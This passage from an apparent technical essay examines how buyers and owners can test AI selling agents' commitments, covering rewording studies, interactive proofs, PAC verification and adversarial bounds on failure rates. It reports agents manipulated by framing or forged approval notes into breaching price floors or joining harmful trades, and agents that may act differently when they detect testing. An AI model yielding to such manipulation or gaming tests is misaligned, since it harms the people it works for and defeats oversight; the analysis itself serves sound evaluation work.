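Not every change of wording has an effect. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,049 games in which one agent held $100 and had instructions to keep as much as it could, while another tried to raise money from it. The agent asking for money spoke for one identifiable person in need in half of the games, and for a group in a humanitarian crisis in the other half. The agents named a particular person in 80% of their messages in the first version and 44% in the second. But the holders gave away 19.8% of the money in the first version and 22.0% in the second, a difference that was not significant (*p* = 0.27).

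A result like this may only mean that the experiment was too small. Sadab and colleagues therefore also ran an *equivalence test*, which assumes the effect is larger than some limit and checks whether the data rule that out. They ruled out an effect of more than 0.2 standard deviations in either direction, about $6.50 of the $100, but could not rule out one of 0.15. They also checked whether the change had helped some requesting agents and hurt others, and found no more variation than chance would produce.

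Which agent held the money mattered far more. It accounted for 47% of the variation in the amounts, compared with 2% for the agent that asked. When the researchers left out the most extreme agents, the figures were 22% and 4%. Sadab and colleagues limit the finding to the single clause they changed. Their requesting agents could not use deception, and a more carefully optimized message might do better. In 2024, Bianchi and colleagues found that an agent told to fake desperation could increase its payoff by 20% against the standard GPT-4, which is now a very old model.

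In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) changed only how they described a probability. They asked seven models for advice on 240 decisions about health, money, careers and legal disputes, giving either the chance that something would succeed or the matching chance that it wouldn't. The models could recommend "yes", "no" or "uncertain", and the recommendation changed with the wording in 32.4% of cases. It switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.6% of cases. All the other changes were between "uncertain" and a definite answer.

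Zhang and colleagues also ran the control in a smaller experiment with three of the models, asking every question three times in each wording. Repeats of the same wording disagreed 7.1% of the time, even with the randomness set to zero. Answers to different wordings disagreed 34.3% of the time, so chance explains only a small part of that disagreement. When the question stated both probabilities, disagreement fell to 6.7%, which supports putting every offer into one form.

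Two experiments on gain and loss wording in markets gave different results. In *A Push Down the Mountain* (2026), a counterparty asked an AI trading agent to join in trades that hurt other investors. The agent complied with 5% of requests when the wording was neutral, 10% when it emphasized gains, 25% when it emphasized losses and 33% when it was about blame. Each figure comes from 60 requests in only ten simulated episodes, and the effect was strongest in the early requests. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) tested gain and loss wording on agents from four model families that were bidding in auctions. On average, the agents bid too low by 2.67 without either wording, 3.44 with loss wording and 2.51 with gain wording. The gain effects were small and differed between models.

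In *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026) also tested rewordings outside negotiation. They gave seven models 19 science problems, each in eight versions, including a paraphrase, a shorter version and one with the facts in a different order. They scored each solution by how closely its text resembled a reference solution and counted an answer as stable if the score changed by less than 0.05. The most stable model met this standard 79.6% of the time and the least stable 27.0%.

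These rates mix the effect of wording with chance. The models ran with a fair amount of randomness, and de Zarzà and colleagues ran each version only once. They included the unchanged problem as a baseline, but one run can't show how much a model's answers vary when the wording stays the same. They also conclude that larger models are less robust, which their figures don't clearly support. In two of the three model families they tested in two sizes, the larger model had the higher stability rate.

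These studies differ in how much of the situation they changed. Eom and Khandwekar changed every word that the agents read or wrote, except for a few technical instructions. Sadab and colleagues changed one clause in the instructions to the agent that was asking, so the holder saw only its effect on the messages. Zhang and colleagues changed one number and the phrase around it, but the model that had to decide saw the change directly. So it isn't surprising that one team found no effect and the others found large ones.

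The agent's own instructions probably matter too. Language made no difference to buyers told to cooperate, and the appeal made little difference to holders told to keep the money. The largest gap in the Korean study came from buyers given no special instructions. This suggests that an agent with a clear price floor would hold it more consistently than these agents held their bargaining style. But the trading agent's behavior is a reason not to assume this, because it rarely went along under neutral wording and did so five times as often under loss wording. The two language studies measured deals and prices, not breaches of a declared floor, so owners would have to test this on their own agents.

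### When two wordings are not the same offer

Critics of consistency tests can object that wording often carries real information. A buyer who writes in Portuguese may live somewhere that costs more to ship to. A buyer who stresses the cost of a late delivery may be willing to pay more for a fast one. An offer in another currency may come with a bank fee, and a buyer who splits an order in two may want the option to cancel half. An agent that quotes a different price in these cases may be doing its job well. Zheng and colleagues' definition requires a relation to hold for every correct system, so giving different answers to two offers that really differ is not evidence against the agent.

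A tester can check that two versions of an offer are equivalent before comparing the agent's actions. Guo, Aleti and colleagues (2024) did this in *MORTAR* for chatbots that answer a series of connected questions. They created new conversations by reordering, removing or repeating some of the questions. A later question such as "When did she move there?" makes no sense if the question that introduced the person and the place is gone. Their program checks whether the changed conversation still contains the information that the later question depends on. If it does, the chatbot should give the same answer as before, and otherwise it should not.

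In the prepaid order, the agent should still ship the goods if testers remove a remark about the weather from the conversation, but not if they remove the payment record. An agent that ships in both cases would pass a test that checked only for consistency, even though it ignores the payment.

Equivalence is harder to check for wording than for missing information, and it usually takes human judgment. Two people reviewed all of Zhang and colleagues' scenarios to make sure the paired questions described the same decision. In the Korean study, one fluent speaker checked the translated advertisements line by line, and the researchers still weren't sure the instructions had the same force. An owner might also dismiss every embarrassing result by claiming the two offers weren't the same, so the owner and the counterparty should agree on the list of relations before testing.

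When a commitment has a clear condition, a simpler option is to apply the relation only to that condition, not to everything the agent does. Shipping costs may justify a price of 130 in one language and 120 in another, but nothing that a buyer's wording reveals can justify a price of 95, because the owner promised that the agent would never sell below 100 to anyone. Testers can therefore let the price vary and require only that it stay at 100 or above in every version. They lose the early warning that a changing price would give, so it makes sense to record the prices anyway and look into any large gap.

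### An agent that is wrong every time

An agent can be consistent and still breach its commitment every time. It might accept 80 in every language, currency and order of issues after committing to refuse it, or take every prepayment and never ship anything. Zheng and colleagues define a metamorphic relation as a necessary condition for correctness, but satisfying one is not sufficient. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about advice, which can be stable and still be bad.

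*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example. Four small language models negotiated the sale of a house. The seller would go no lower than $225,000 and the buyer no higher than $235,000, and neither knew the other's limit. In one version the agents wrote to each other freely, and in the other they could only exchange numbers. The median price for each model differed by at most $500 between the versions, so the models would have looked very consistent in a test that compared prices. But sellers running on GPT-4.1-mini tended to reveal their lowest price early in both versions. Their median sale was at exactly $225,000 each time, whereas people in the same experiment settled at $230,000. These models are now well out of date, but an agent with the same fault would still pass a consistency test.

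Testers can catch such an agent by also checking each action directly wherever they have a rule for it. Chen and his co-authors designed their method to supplement other ways of choosing tests. For the selling agent, testers could take the conversations from a random sample and the hardest ones from an adversarial search, check every price against the floor, and then rerun the same conversations in different words.

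Rewording can't make up for a poor choice of starting conversations, because a faithful paraphrase won't mention a charity that the original leaves out. If 500 pairs show no disagreement, the rule of three puts the disagreement rate below 0.6% at 95% confidence. That bound applies only to rewordings produced in the same way, and buyers may search for a wording that gets the answer they want.

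## The case for interactive proofs

Random testers, adversarial searchers and people who reword offers get no help from the owner beyond access to the policy. But the owner usually knows the agent best, since it has the training records and a list of the failures it fixed. It also often has far more computing power than the buyer. Supporters of interactive proofs think the owner should use these advantages to help convince the buyer, through an exchange that is very likely to expose a dishonest owner.

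### Two balls behind a buyer's back

Suppose a seller offers two balls, one red and one green, to a buyer who can't tell the colors apart and suspects that the balls are identical. The buyer shows the seller one ball in each hand, puts his hands behind his back, flips a coin to decide whether to swap the balls, and shows them again. The seller has to say whether the buyer swapped them.

The seller answers correctly every time if the colors differ, but can only guess if they are the same, and is then right half of the time. The chance of guessing correctly in all 20 rounds is 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million.

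An *interactive proof* is an exchange between a *prover*, who makes a claim and may be lying, and a *verifier*, who asks questions chosen partly at random and then accepts or rejects the claim. It must have two properties. *Completeness* means that an honest prover with a true claim can nearly always convince the verifier. *Soundness* means that any prover has only a small probability of convincing the verifier of a false claim, whatever its strategy and however much computing power it has.

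The buyer ends up convinced without learning to see colors, but the method works only if he hides the coin flip from the seller. If a mirror behind the buyer revealed the flip, a seller with two identical balls would pass every round.

In the classical theory, from the 1980s, the verifier has limited time and the honest prover may have unlimited computing power. An owner needs a proof it can give with the computing power it has, so researchers also study *doubly efficient* proofs, in which the honest prover's work is limited too. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) applies these to AI safety and also requires the verifier to consult an outside source of answers, such as a human judge, only a few times relative to the size of the problem.

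### Whether a model is nearly the best of its kind

Shafer (2026), in *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, illustrates the problem with a company that sells AI models. The company says it collected good data and trained a good model, and it invites the buyer to try it. If the model is 80% accurate, the buyer still doesn't know whether that is good. Perhaps no model could do better on this task, or perhaps a competent company would have reached 95%.

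Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, turned this into a mathematical question, which they call *PAC verification*. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the standard theoretical model of learning from examples. Let *D* be a distribution over pairs (*x*, *y*), where *x* is a case and *y* is its correct yes-or-no label. The *loss* of a model *h*, written L(*h*), is the probability that it gives the wrong label to a case drawn from *D*. Let *H* be a class of models and L(*H*) the lowest loss that any model in the class can reach. The model *h* is good enough if

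L(*h*) ≤ L(*H*) + ε

where ε is the tolerance. A class is PAC verifiable if there is a verifier and an honest prover such that, for any chosen ε and δ:

- Completeness: after talking to the honest prover, the verifier outputs a good enough model with probability at least 1 − δ.
- Soundness: whatever any prover does, the probability that the verifier outputs a model that isn't good enough is at most δ.

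Neither side knows *D*, but both can draw cases from it. Goldwasser and colleagues also allow a weaker version in which the loss only has to be below α × L(*H*) + ε, for some α such as 2.

The prover's help matters only when the lowest possible loss is unknown. If some model in the class makes no mistakes, L(*H*) is zero, and the verifier can run the proposed model on random cases and count its errors. Many commitments are like this. An agent can always refuse to sell below 100, so the lowest possible breach rate is zero, and a buyer again relies on random testing to learn how close the agent comes to it. A proof is more useful when an owner promises that its agent will do a hard task about as well as any system of its kind could.

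### A certificate that no other rule does much better

For example, suppose a shop's agent has to decide whether to ship an order before the bank confirms the payment. A vendor sells the shop a rule that gives each payment a score from 0 to 1 and trusts it if the score is at least 0.5. The rule is wrong about 16% of payments. The vendor says that no other cutoff would do much better, and proves it with what Goldwasser and colleagues call a *certificate of loss*:

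1. The vendor sends the shop the cutoff and two other scores, 0.45 and 0.47. It claims that 8% of all payments score below 0.45 and clear anyway, and that another 8% score 0.47 or more and bounce.
2. The shop works out what this would imply. Any cutoff of 0.45 or higher rejects every good payment in the low group. Any cutoff of 0.47 or lower accepts every bad payment in the high group. Every possible cutoff does at least one of these, so if the vendor's figures are right, every cutoff is wrong about at least 8% of payments.
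3. The shop draws its own random payments, waits to see which ones clear, and measures both groups and the rule's overall error. With 1,300 payments, it can estimate each share to within about two percentage points at 95% confidence.
4. If the figures match, the shop accepts the rule. Otherwise it rejects it.

The shop now knows that the rule's loss is at most about twice the best possible. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an honest vendor with the best cutoff can always find a suitable pair of scores, but the certificate accounts for only half of the true loss, which is why α is 2.

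For a single cutoff, the shop needs about as many labeled payments to check a vendor's certificate as to find a good cutoff itself. Checking can take fewer when there are many cutoffs, such as one for each of *d* kinds of customer. Finding them all would take a number of labeled payments proportional to *d*. Checking a certificate, which now has a pair of scores for each kind of customer, takes a number that grows roughly with the square root of *d*.

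The shop can do this without measuring each group separately, because it only has to check whether the whole set of claimed shares is right. Suppose the vendor's figures imply that payments are spread evenly over 10,000 groups. A random sample of 1,000 payments contains 499,500 pairs, so about 50 pairs should fall in the same group. If the payments are really spread evenly over only half of the groups, about 100 pairs should. The shop can tell the difference even though it has seen no payments from most of the groups.

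The proven saving is still far from practical. The bound on the verifier's sample includes a factor of 1/ε^6. With an ε of 0.1 and 10,000 cutoffs, the bound is about a billion labeled payments before constants, compared with a million for learning the cutoffs from scratch. Goldwasser and colleagues believe that 1/ε² would be enough, which would reduce the billion to about 90,000. The honest vendor also needs far more data than an ordinary learner, since its sample grows with the cube of *d*.

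### Letting the owner do the labeling

Labeling is sometimes the part that takes the most work. A program can read a price field, but a person may have to read a whole conversation to decide whether an agent handled a prepaid order properly. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a way to delegate this labeling, which they call *query delegation*. The verifier collects many unlabeled cases and sends them to the prover, who labels each one. The verifier then compares a small random sample with labels it has obtained independently. If they match, it trains a model itself on all of the prover's labels.

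If the prover lies about more than 5% of the labels, 60 random checks will miss this less than 5% of the time. Training a model of moderate complexity to a tolerance of 5% could take about 400,000 labels. (This ignores constants and assumes a value of 1,000 for the *VC dimension*, a standard measure of how rich a class of models is.) The prover can still lie about a few labels, but the usual training method tolerates a small share of wrong ones. The verifier saves labels but not computation, since it does all the training.

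Delegation doesn't help much with showing that breaches are rare. Suppose the owner labels a million of its agent's conversations and reports no breaches. To conclude that fewer than 0.1% of them contain a breach, the buyer has to rule out that the owner lied on 0.1% or more of the labels, which takes about 3,000 random checks. The buyer could support the same limit by labeling about 3,000 random conversations without the owner's help.

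In a more elaborate protocol from Goldwasser and colleagues, the prover can answer questions about any input, while the verifier has only random examples. For example, a rule might check whether certain bits of its input contain an odd number of ones. Someone who chooses the inputs can find the relevant bits by flipping one bit at a time. Researchers believe that finding them from random examples is extremely hard if some of the labels are wrong. The verifier therefore runs a search that needs chosen inputs and asks the prover for each answer. It arranges the questions so that it already knows the answers to a random subset, and it rejects the prover if any of those are wrong. This works for any function built from a small number of such odd-or-even rules, which covers decision trees and several other standard classes.

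*On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Rajgopal and colleagues, 2024) develops this trick further. The verifier prepares all its questions in advance and hides one example with a known answer among them. Each question on its own looks like a random input, so the prover can't tell which one is the check. If the prover lies about one of 50 questions, the verifier has a 1 in 50 chance of catching it. Repeating the exchange 150 times raises this chance to about 95%.

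A buyer testing an AI agent would likewise have to make the tests look like ordinary customers' messages. Otherwise the agent could recognize that it was being tested, just as the diesel cars did during emissions tests.

### How much a verifier can save

Verifying doesn't always take fewer random samples than learning. Goldwasser and colleagues constructed a sequence of model classes for which the verifier needs about as many as a learner, whatever access the prover has. Mutreja and Shafer (2022) then proved in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* that, for any class of VC dimension *d*, the verifier needs at least on the order of √*d*/ε² random samples if the proof has to work for all distributions. Since learning takes on the order of *d*/ε², the saving in terms of *d* is at most quadratic.

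Their argument uses *d* cases that are all equally likely. In one version of the world, each label is a fair coin flip, so no model can have a loss below 50%. In the other, the labels lean slightly one way or the other, and the best model has a loss of 50% minus ε. A verifier has to tell these worlds apart, because a model with a loss of 50% is the best possible only in the first. Earlier work in statistics showed that this takes about √*d*/ε² samples. The much larger savings from query delegation don't contradict this, because that method assumes that every case has one fixed correct label the prover can look up.

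Mutreja and Shafer also gave a protocol that comes close to the limit. It covers models that output yes when the input falls in any of *d* intervals on a line, which include the shop's cutoffs, and it removes the factor of 2 from the guarantee. With 10,000 intervals and an ε of 0.1, the verifier needs about 32,000 samples, ignoring constant factors.

They also propose a definition that fits ordinary practice better. Companies rarely know whether training has produced nearly the best model in a class, and with large neural networks they usually can't prove it. Mutreja and Shafer therefore let the prover claim only that its model is about as good as the one a specified algorithm would produce on average. They show that the verifier can save samples for certain algorithms that work by estimating averages over the data, such as one for choosing an investment portfolio with the help of advice.

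Gur and colleagues extended PAC verification to further classes. One is functions that depend on only *k* of their *n* inputs, when it isn't known in advance which *k*. A learner needs more examples as *n* grows, but the number a verifier needs depends only on *k* and ε. Another is shallow logical circuits that can also compute parity (whether a count is odd or even). Nobody knows how to learn these circuits efficiently from random examples alone, but with a prover's help a verifier can get a model whose loss is within a moderate factor of the best.

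Both results assume that every string of bits is equally likely as an input. That assumption is natural in the theory of computing, but under it a selling agent would receive almost nothing but gibberish.

The problem becomes almost trivial if there is no limit on the honest prover's computing power. Gur and colleagues show that a verifier can then handle any class of functions, on any distribution, with on the order of 1/ε labeled examples. The prover searches the entire class for the best-fitting model and proves that it searched correctly. No company could do this for a class as large as modern neural networks. The theory is still developing. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) shows that PAC verification is nearly equivalent to a form of the problem the shop faced, checking whether data come from a claimed distribution.

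### What a proof about a distribution leaves out

An owner might offer a proof of something simpler, that it ran a particular test and got a particular score. Cryptographers can already build such proofs for neural networks without revealing the weights. But Goldwasser and colleagues warn that proving a computation was done as promised doesn't make the result good. A company that trains on skewed data can prove that it trained exactly as promised and still deliver a poor model. An owner who chose easy test conversations could likewise prove a perfect score.

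PAC verification avoids this problem because the verifier draws some of the cases itself. But its guarantee is still about the average over a distribution, so, like random testing, it gives little assurance about a situation that an interested party picks. The guarantee is also relative to the best model in the class. If the best available agent mishandles 15% of orders, an owner can prove that its agent is nearly the best, and the buyer will still face about a 15% chance of a problem.

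Interactive proofs can establish worst-case guarantees as well as averages. A theorem known as IP = PSPACE implies that a verifier with little computing power can check any claim that a computer with limited memory could settle, however long it took. For example, the owner of a selling agent with published weights and no randomness might claim that no message of up to 100 words will make it sell below 100. A computer could settle this by trying every message in turn and reusing its memory, so an interactive proof of the guarantee exists. But with the known general methods, an honest owner would have to do about as much work as trying all 10^400 messages. A practical proof would need a shortcut based on the agent's structure, and nobody has one for large language models.

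### Models trained to prove their own answers

An owner can have the model prove each answer as it gives it, instead of proving something about the whole policy. Amit and colleagues call models that do this *self-proving models*. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes their approach as one in which people write a fixed verifier and the trained model has to convince it of every answer. The verifier must be sound against every prover, but how often the model convinces it is an average over a distribution of inputs.

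For example, suppose a model outputs 12 as the greatest common divisor of 204 and 120, along with the equation 12 = 3 × 204 − 5 × 120. The verifier checks that 12 divides both numbers and that the equation is right. Any number that divides both 204 and 120 must also divide 3 × 204 − 5 × 120, so no common divisor can be larger than 12. The verifier doesn't have to find the divisor itself, and the proof is valid regardless of how the model was trained or who picked the two numbers.

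This division between soundness and success is very useful for commitments because a buyer who searches for an awkward input might get the model to fail to prove its answer, but can't get the verifier to accept a wrong one, except with a small probability. The few lines of code that reject any contract below 100 are such a verifier, with the contract's price field as the only proof required. For the prepaid order, the most a verifier could do is reject a false report that the goods have shipped.

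People can write out a full verifier for only a few tasks, so researchers have also tried to train one. Anil and colleagues introduced *prover-verifier games*, in which a powerful prover and a weaker verifier learn by playing against each other. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, researchers have mainly used such games in training, to make a model's outputs easier to check. Researchers studying *neural interactive proofs* have examined which versions of the game have stable outcomes that amount to valid proofs. They ran experiments on a toy problem, deciding whether two networks of points have the same structure, and on a task in which language models judged whether code was correct.

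*Verify to Amplify* (2026) keeps the model that writes the answers fixed and trains a verifier to check its reasoning. The paper proves that a verifier trained to imitate records of perfect verification can fail when the model changes what it writes in response to feedback, because the verifier's own small mistakes lead to exchanges unlike any in the records. A verifier that learned by interacting with the model succeeded in the same case. A buyer who trains a checker on old conversations with an agent should expect the same kind of failure.

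*Trust but Verify* (2026) skips the training and uses ready-made language models as prover and verifier, letting their exchange determine whether to report an answer or abstain. It states that "the formal guarantees of interactive proofs do not transfer" to this setting. In the classical theory, the verifier is an algorithm that carries out every check exactly, whereas a language model can misread a step or be talked out of an objection. A prover that is better at arguing than the verifier is at checking may get a false claim accepted, so the system is no longer sound against every prover. Such a system can still be useful, but the evidence for it is its record on test questions, which is the kind of evidence the proof was supposed to improve on.

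### When random tests can cover every input

For some functions, a program that is right on most inputs can be made reliable on every input, including one chosen by an opponent. *Systematic Use of Random Self-Reducibility against Physical Attacks* (2024) explains the property that makes this possible, *random self-reducibility*. A function has this property if its value at any input can be computed from its values at random inputs.

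Take the function *f*(*x*) = 37*x*, where *x* is a whole number from 0 to 999 and only the last three digits of the result count. Suppose a program *P* computes it correctly except on 10 of the 1,000 inputs, and an opponent who knows the bad inputs asks for *f*(412), which is one of them. Instead of running *P* on 412, the user picks a random number *r* and computes

*P*(412 + *r*) − *P*(*r*)

again keeping only the last three digits. If *r* is 305, the program gives *P*(717) = 529 and *P*(305) = 285, and the difference is 244. This is the right answer, because 37 × 412 = 15,244. The method works because *f* is *linear*, meaning that *f*(*x* + *r*) = *f*(*x*) + *f*(*r*).

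Both 305 and 717 are equally likely to be any of the 1,000 possible inputs, so each has a 1% chance of being a bad one, whatever number the opponent asked about. The chance that at least one of them is bad is at most 2%. The user can then repeat the calculation nine times with fresh random numbers and take the majority answer, which is wrong only if at least five of the nine tries are wrong:

Σ (from *j* = 5 to 9) C(9, *j*) 0.02^*j* 0.98^(9 − *j*) ≈ 0.0000004

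If a program is wrong 1% of the time, a corrected version that runs it 18 times has about a 0.4 in a million chance of error on any input. This turns an average into a worst-case guarantee, as long as the user uses the corrected program rather than the original. Testers can show with 95% confidence that the original is wrong at most 1% of the time if it passes 300 random tests without an error.

Testers don't need to know the right answers in advance. They can pick random pairs *x* and *y* and check that *P*(*x*) + *P*(*y*) = *P*(*x* + *y*), which is a metamorphic relation like those for the selling agent. *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning* (2026) works through the classic proof, for strings of bits, that if a program passes this test often enough, the corrected version is exactly linear. A program that computes 38*x* would also pass, but in this example a linear function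 is determined by its value at 1, so testers only have to check that the corrected program returns 37 for input 1.

The same approach works for more complicated formulas. *Near-Maximum Circuit Lower Bounds for Exponential Time with Merlin-Arthur Queries* (2026) states a version for polynomials, which are sums of products of variables. Even if the program is wrong on up to a quarter of its inputs, the correction gives the right value at every input with a probability of at least two thirds. Repeating the correction can raise this probability. The polynomial's degree has to be small compared with the size of the number system.

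Parts of an agent's work have this structure. At fixed unit prices, an invoice total is a linear function of the quantities, so an owner could correct an unreliable program that computes it, although ordinary arithmetic would be easier. The decision to accept an offer doesn't have this structure. An owner can't work out from what the selling agent does with two random messages whether it should accept 95 from a buyer with a forged note from head office, and no operation on messages plays the role of adding *r*.

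An owner could try to imitate this by rewording each incoming message at random nine times and having the agent follow the majority of its decisions. This might help against a trick that depends on exact wording. But if the agent believes forged notes, nine faithful rewordings of one are all likely to fool it. In the arithmetic example, each question the program received was completely random and revealed nothing about the number the opponent had chosen. A reworded offer, by contrast, has to keep the meaning the buyer chose.

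## Why a failure rate says little once an interested party picks the situation

In the arithmetic example, the opponent's choice did no harm because the user replaced the chosen number with random ones before running the program. A selling agent, however, has to answer the message the buyer wrote. Test results therefore predict the agent's behavior in a deal only if the buyer's messages resemble those in the tests, and a buyer who would gain from a breach has good reason to write something different.

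### What comes first

The rule of three relies on a guarantee that holds for any test distribution. The order of its steps matters:

1. Take any policy and any distribution *D*.
2. Draw *n* situations independently from *D* and run the policy on each.
3. If the policy's failure rate on *D* is above ε, the probability that all *n* runs are clean is at most (1 − ε)^*n*.

For 3,000 tests and an ε of 0.1%, this probability is about 5%. The words "any distribution" don't cover hostile buyers, because *D* is the same in steps 2 and 3. Testers can get a limit for people who haggle in English by drawing tests from such people, and another for people with forged invoices by drawing tests from them. In each case they fix the distribution before the first draw, but the buyer picks a message afterwards.

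Learning theory has the same structure. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, 2023) starts from the standard definition, in which a successful learner must do well on any distribution, but its later mistakes are measured on the same distribution its training examples came from.

An owner would prefer to test once and then have the limit hold for every distribution *P* that buyers might bring. But *P* could put all its weight on a single situation *s*, and the failure rate would then be *b*(*s*), the probability of a breach in *s*. A limit of ε for every *P* is therefore a limit of ε on the probability of a breach in every situation. If ε is zero, this is the worst-case guarantee. To cover every *P* with one test, the owner needs to limit the maximum of *b*(*s*) rather than an average, and a random sample can't support that claim when it misses most situations.

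Montasser's thesis is mostly about an intermediate case, in which a situation is drawn at random from *D* and an adversary may then change it within limits. The *robust risk* is the probability that at least one of the permitted changes causes a mistake. Suppose each buyer's message has 100 possible wordings, and the selling agent gives in to exactly one of them. The failure rate is 1% if buyers choose their wording at random and 100% if they all use the one that works, though the agent and the underlying messages are the same.

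### How far the rate can rise

How much worse the rate can get depends on how much more common a situation is in use than in the tests. Let *D*(*s*) be the probability of situation *s* in the tests and *P*(*s*) its probability in use. Let *R_D* and *R_P* be the two failure rates, and let ρ be the largest value of *P*(*s*)/*D*(*s*) over all situations. Then

*R_P* = Σ *P*(*s*) *b*(*s*) = Σ [*P*(*s*)/*D*(*s*)] *D*(*s*) *b*(*s*) ≤ ρ Σ *D*(*s*) *b*(*s*) = ρ *R_D*

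The failure rate in use is at most the tested rate times the largest ratio of a situation's probability in use to its probability in testing. These ratios are the weights used in importance sampling, where testers know each weight and can correct for it. When an interested party picks the situations, testers know at most an upper bound on the weights.

The second step divides by *D*(*s*), so every situation that can come up in use must have had some chance of coming up in the tests. *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation* (2018) states the same requirement for a related bound. If the testers' simulated buyers never write in Portuguese, the ratio for a Portuguese invoice is infinite, and the bound no longer guarantees a failure rate below 100%.

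Suppose a selling agent can face exactly one million situations, all equally likely in the tests, and sells below its floor in just one of them. Its tested failure rate is one in a million. A buyer who knows the bad situation brings it every time, so that situation's probability rises from one in a million to 1. The ratio of the new probability to the old one is a million, so the bound is a million times one in a million, or 1, which is also the agent's actual failure rate with this buyer.

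More accurate testing would not help the owner here. Even if testers knew the failure rate was exactly one in a million, the buyer would still get the low price every time. If each breach costs $20, the owner loses about $20 over a million ordinary conversations, but $20 on every purchase the informed buyer makes.

Only a failure rate of zero would protect the owner. Testers can establish that rate if there are a million equally likely situations and the agent's policy is deterministic. Any rate below one in a million must then be zero, so about 3 million random tests without a failure would support it at 95% confidence. Running each situation once would take only a million tests and would prove it. Neither method is possible when there are 10^400 messages.

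Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*, prove a more general form of the bound, for predictors that learn from one kind of data, such as book reviews, and are then used on another. They show that this bound is almost tight by taking the cases a predictor gets wrong, multiplying the probability of each by the same factor, and making all other cases a little rarer to compensate. An interested party would do exactly this, so the worst case could arise in practice.

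The simple bound can be far too pessimistic when nobody is trying to cause breaches. Suppose the tests match real use except for one group of messages, which had a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each test but appears in one real conversation in 1,000. The tested failure rate is 0.01%. The simple bound multiplies this rate by the largest ratio between a message's probability in use and its probability in the tests. That ratio is 1,000, so the bound allows a failure rate of 10% in use. One version of the bound from Mansour and colleagues instead uses the average ratio in use, which is about 2, and gives the square root of 2 × 0.01%, or 1.4%. But even if the agent broke its commitment on every message in the group, the true rate would be only about 0.11%.

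Reliability engineers face the same problem. According to Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, one of the main difficulties of reliability testing is that the result is "specific to a particular operational profile", meaning the mix of inputs the system gets in use. The safety standard IEC 61508 assumes that tests and real use have the same distribution of inputs. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, show that when the distributions differ and some inputs are up to *S* times as likely in use as in testing, *N* clean tests are worth only *N*/*S* clean tests drawn from real use.

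In one example, a system passes 3,000 tests spread over five kinds of demand, with only six tests of the rarest kind. If real demands come in the same mix, its failure rate is below 0.1% at 95% confidence. But if the rarest kind makes up 10.2% of real demands instead of 0.2%, it is 51 times as common as it was in the tests. The 3,000 tests then count as only about 59 tests, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 5%. An exact calculation gives 4%, because six passed tests only rule out a failure rate above 39% for that kind of demand, and 39% of 10.2% is 4%.

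This calculation compares kinds of demand rather than single situations. It is valid if the demands within each kind have the same mix in the tests and in use. That is reasonable to assume for a reactor, because the software's weaknesses don't influence how a pipe bursts, but a buyer might look for the cases that the software handles badly. If testers simulate 300 buyers who claim to be from the accounts department, they learn how often such claims work when the simulator writes them. A real buyer can make the one claim that always works, and the ratio for that message may be in the billions.

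### Buyers who learn from refusals

Unlike the buyer discussed so far, most buyers don't already know of a breach, but they can learn from the agent's answers. *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2021) distinguishes between an *oblivious* adversary, which fixes the whole sequence of distributions in advance, and an *adaptive* adversary, which chooses each one after seeing what came before. The guarantee for random tests covers neither, since it assumes the same distribution throughout. But the adaptive adversary can start out knowing nothing about the policy's faults.

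For example, suppose there are 1,000 ways to word an offer of 80, and the selling agent always accepts one of them and always refuses the rest, so its tested failure rate is 0.1%. If buyers pick wordings at random, 2,000 conversations produce about two breaches. An adaptive buyer who never repeats a refused wording finds the accepted one after about 500 attempts on average and then uses it every time, so 2,000 conversations produce about 1,500 breaches.

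A buyer can also learn from refusals where to look next. If an agent replies "I can't go below 100 without approval from head office," the buyer learns which approval to forge. The owner may give similar help by publishing the test results to reassure people, because the buyer can see from the list of languages and tactics covered which ones testers left out.

If the agent acts partly by chance, a buyer may succeed by repeating an offer without rewording it. Suppose the agent accepts a certain offer of 80 only 1% of the time. A buyer who makes that offer in 300 separate conversations has a 95% chance of at least one acceptance. The buyer can ignore the refusals and close the deal on that acceptance, so a 1% failure rate per conversation makes a breach very likely over the whole purchase. The number of attempts may be limited, but each refused one usually takes little time or money.

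### Owners who arrange the exception

With the prepaid order, the owner gains from a breach and doesn't need to search for a situation that causes one. Suppose the agent ships every paid order unless its context contains a note to hold the order for review. When testers replayed past orders, one in 10,000 had such a note, so the measured failure rate was 0.01%. But the owner's staff write the notes. If they add one after a customer pays, the probability that the agent won't ship that customer's order rises from 0.01% to 100%, even though the agent is running the same policy the testers examined.

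Even an accurate failure rate can mislead buyers, because the owner can choose which orders to hold. Suppose the owner takes 9,990 orders worth $20 each and ten worth $50,000 each, then holds only the ten large ones. The agent fails to ship 0.1% of the orders, which might match the tested rate. But those orders account for $500,000 of the $699,800 that customers paid, or 71%. A customer about to place a large order would learn very little from the 0.1% rate.

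A customer with one stuck order would have difficulty proving that the owner is keeping the money, since honest businesses also hold orders for review. The customer sees the same thing whether the owner is keeping the money or checking a suspicious payment. Several large customers who compare their experiences might notice the pattern.

A rival can make a rare situation common by planting a false market report. The selection can also come from the agent's own policy. If the policy responds to signs that it is being tested, the situations that matter are those without such signs, and the tests could never have included them.

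### What defenders of random testing can answer

Defenders of random testing can point out that most customers aren't hostile. Jones and colleagues hope that, for many kinds of risk, past questions are representative of future ones, which would let developers build tests from earlier use or a small trial release. But they note that a trial release can't capture changes over time.

How far this helps depends on the share of hostile buyers. If a share *h* of conversations comes from buyers who know of a breach, and the rest are like the tests, then

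failure rate in use = (1 − *h*) *R_D* + *h*

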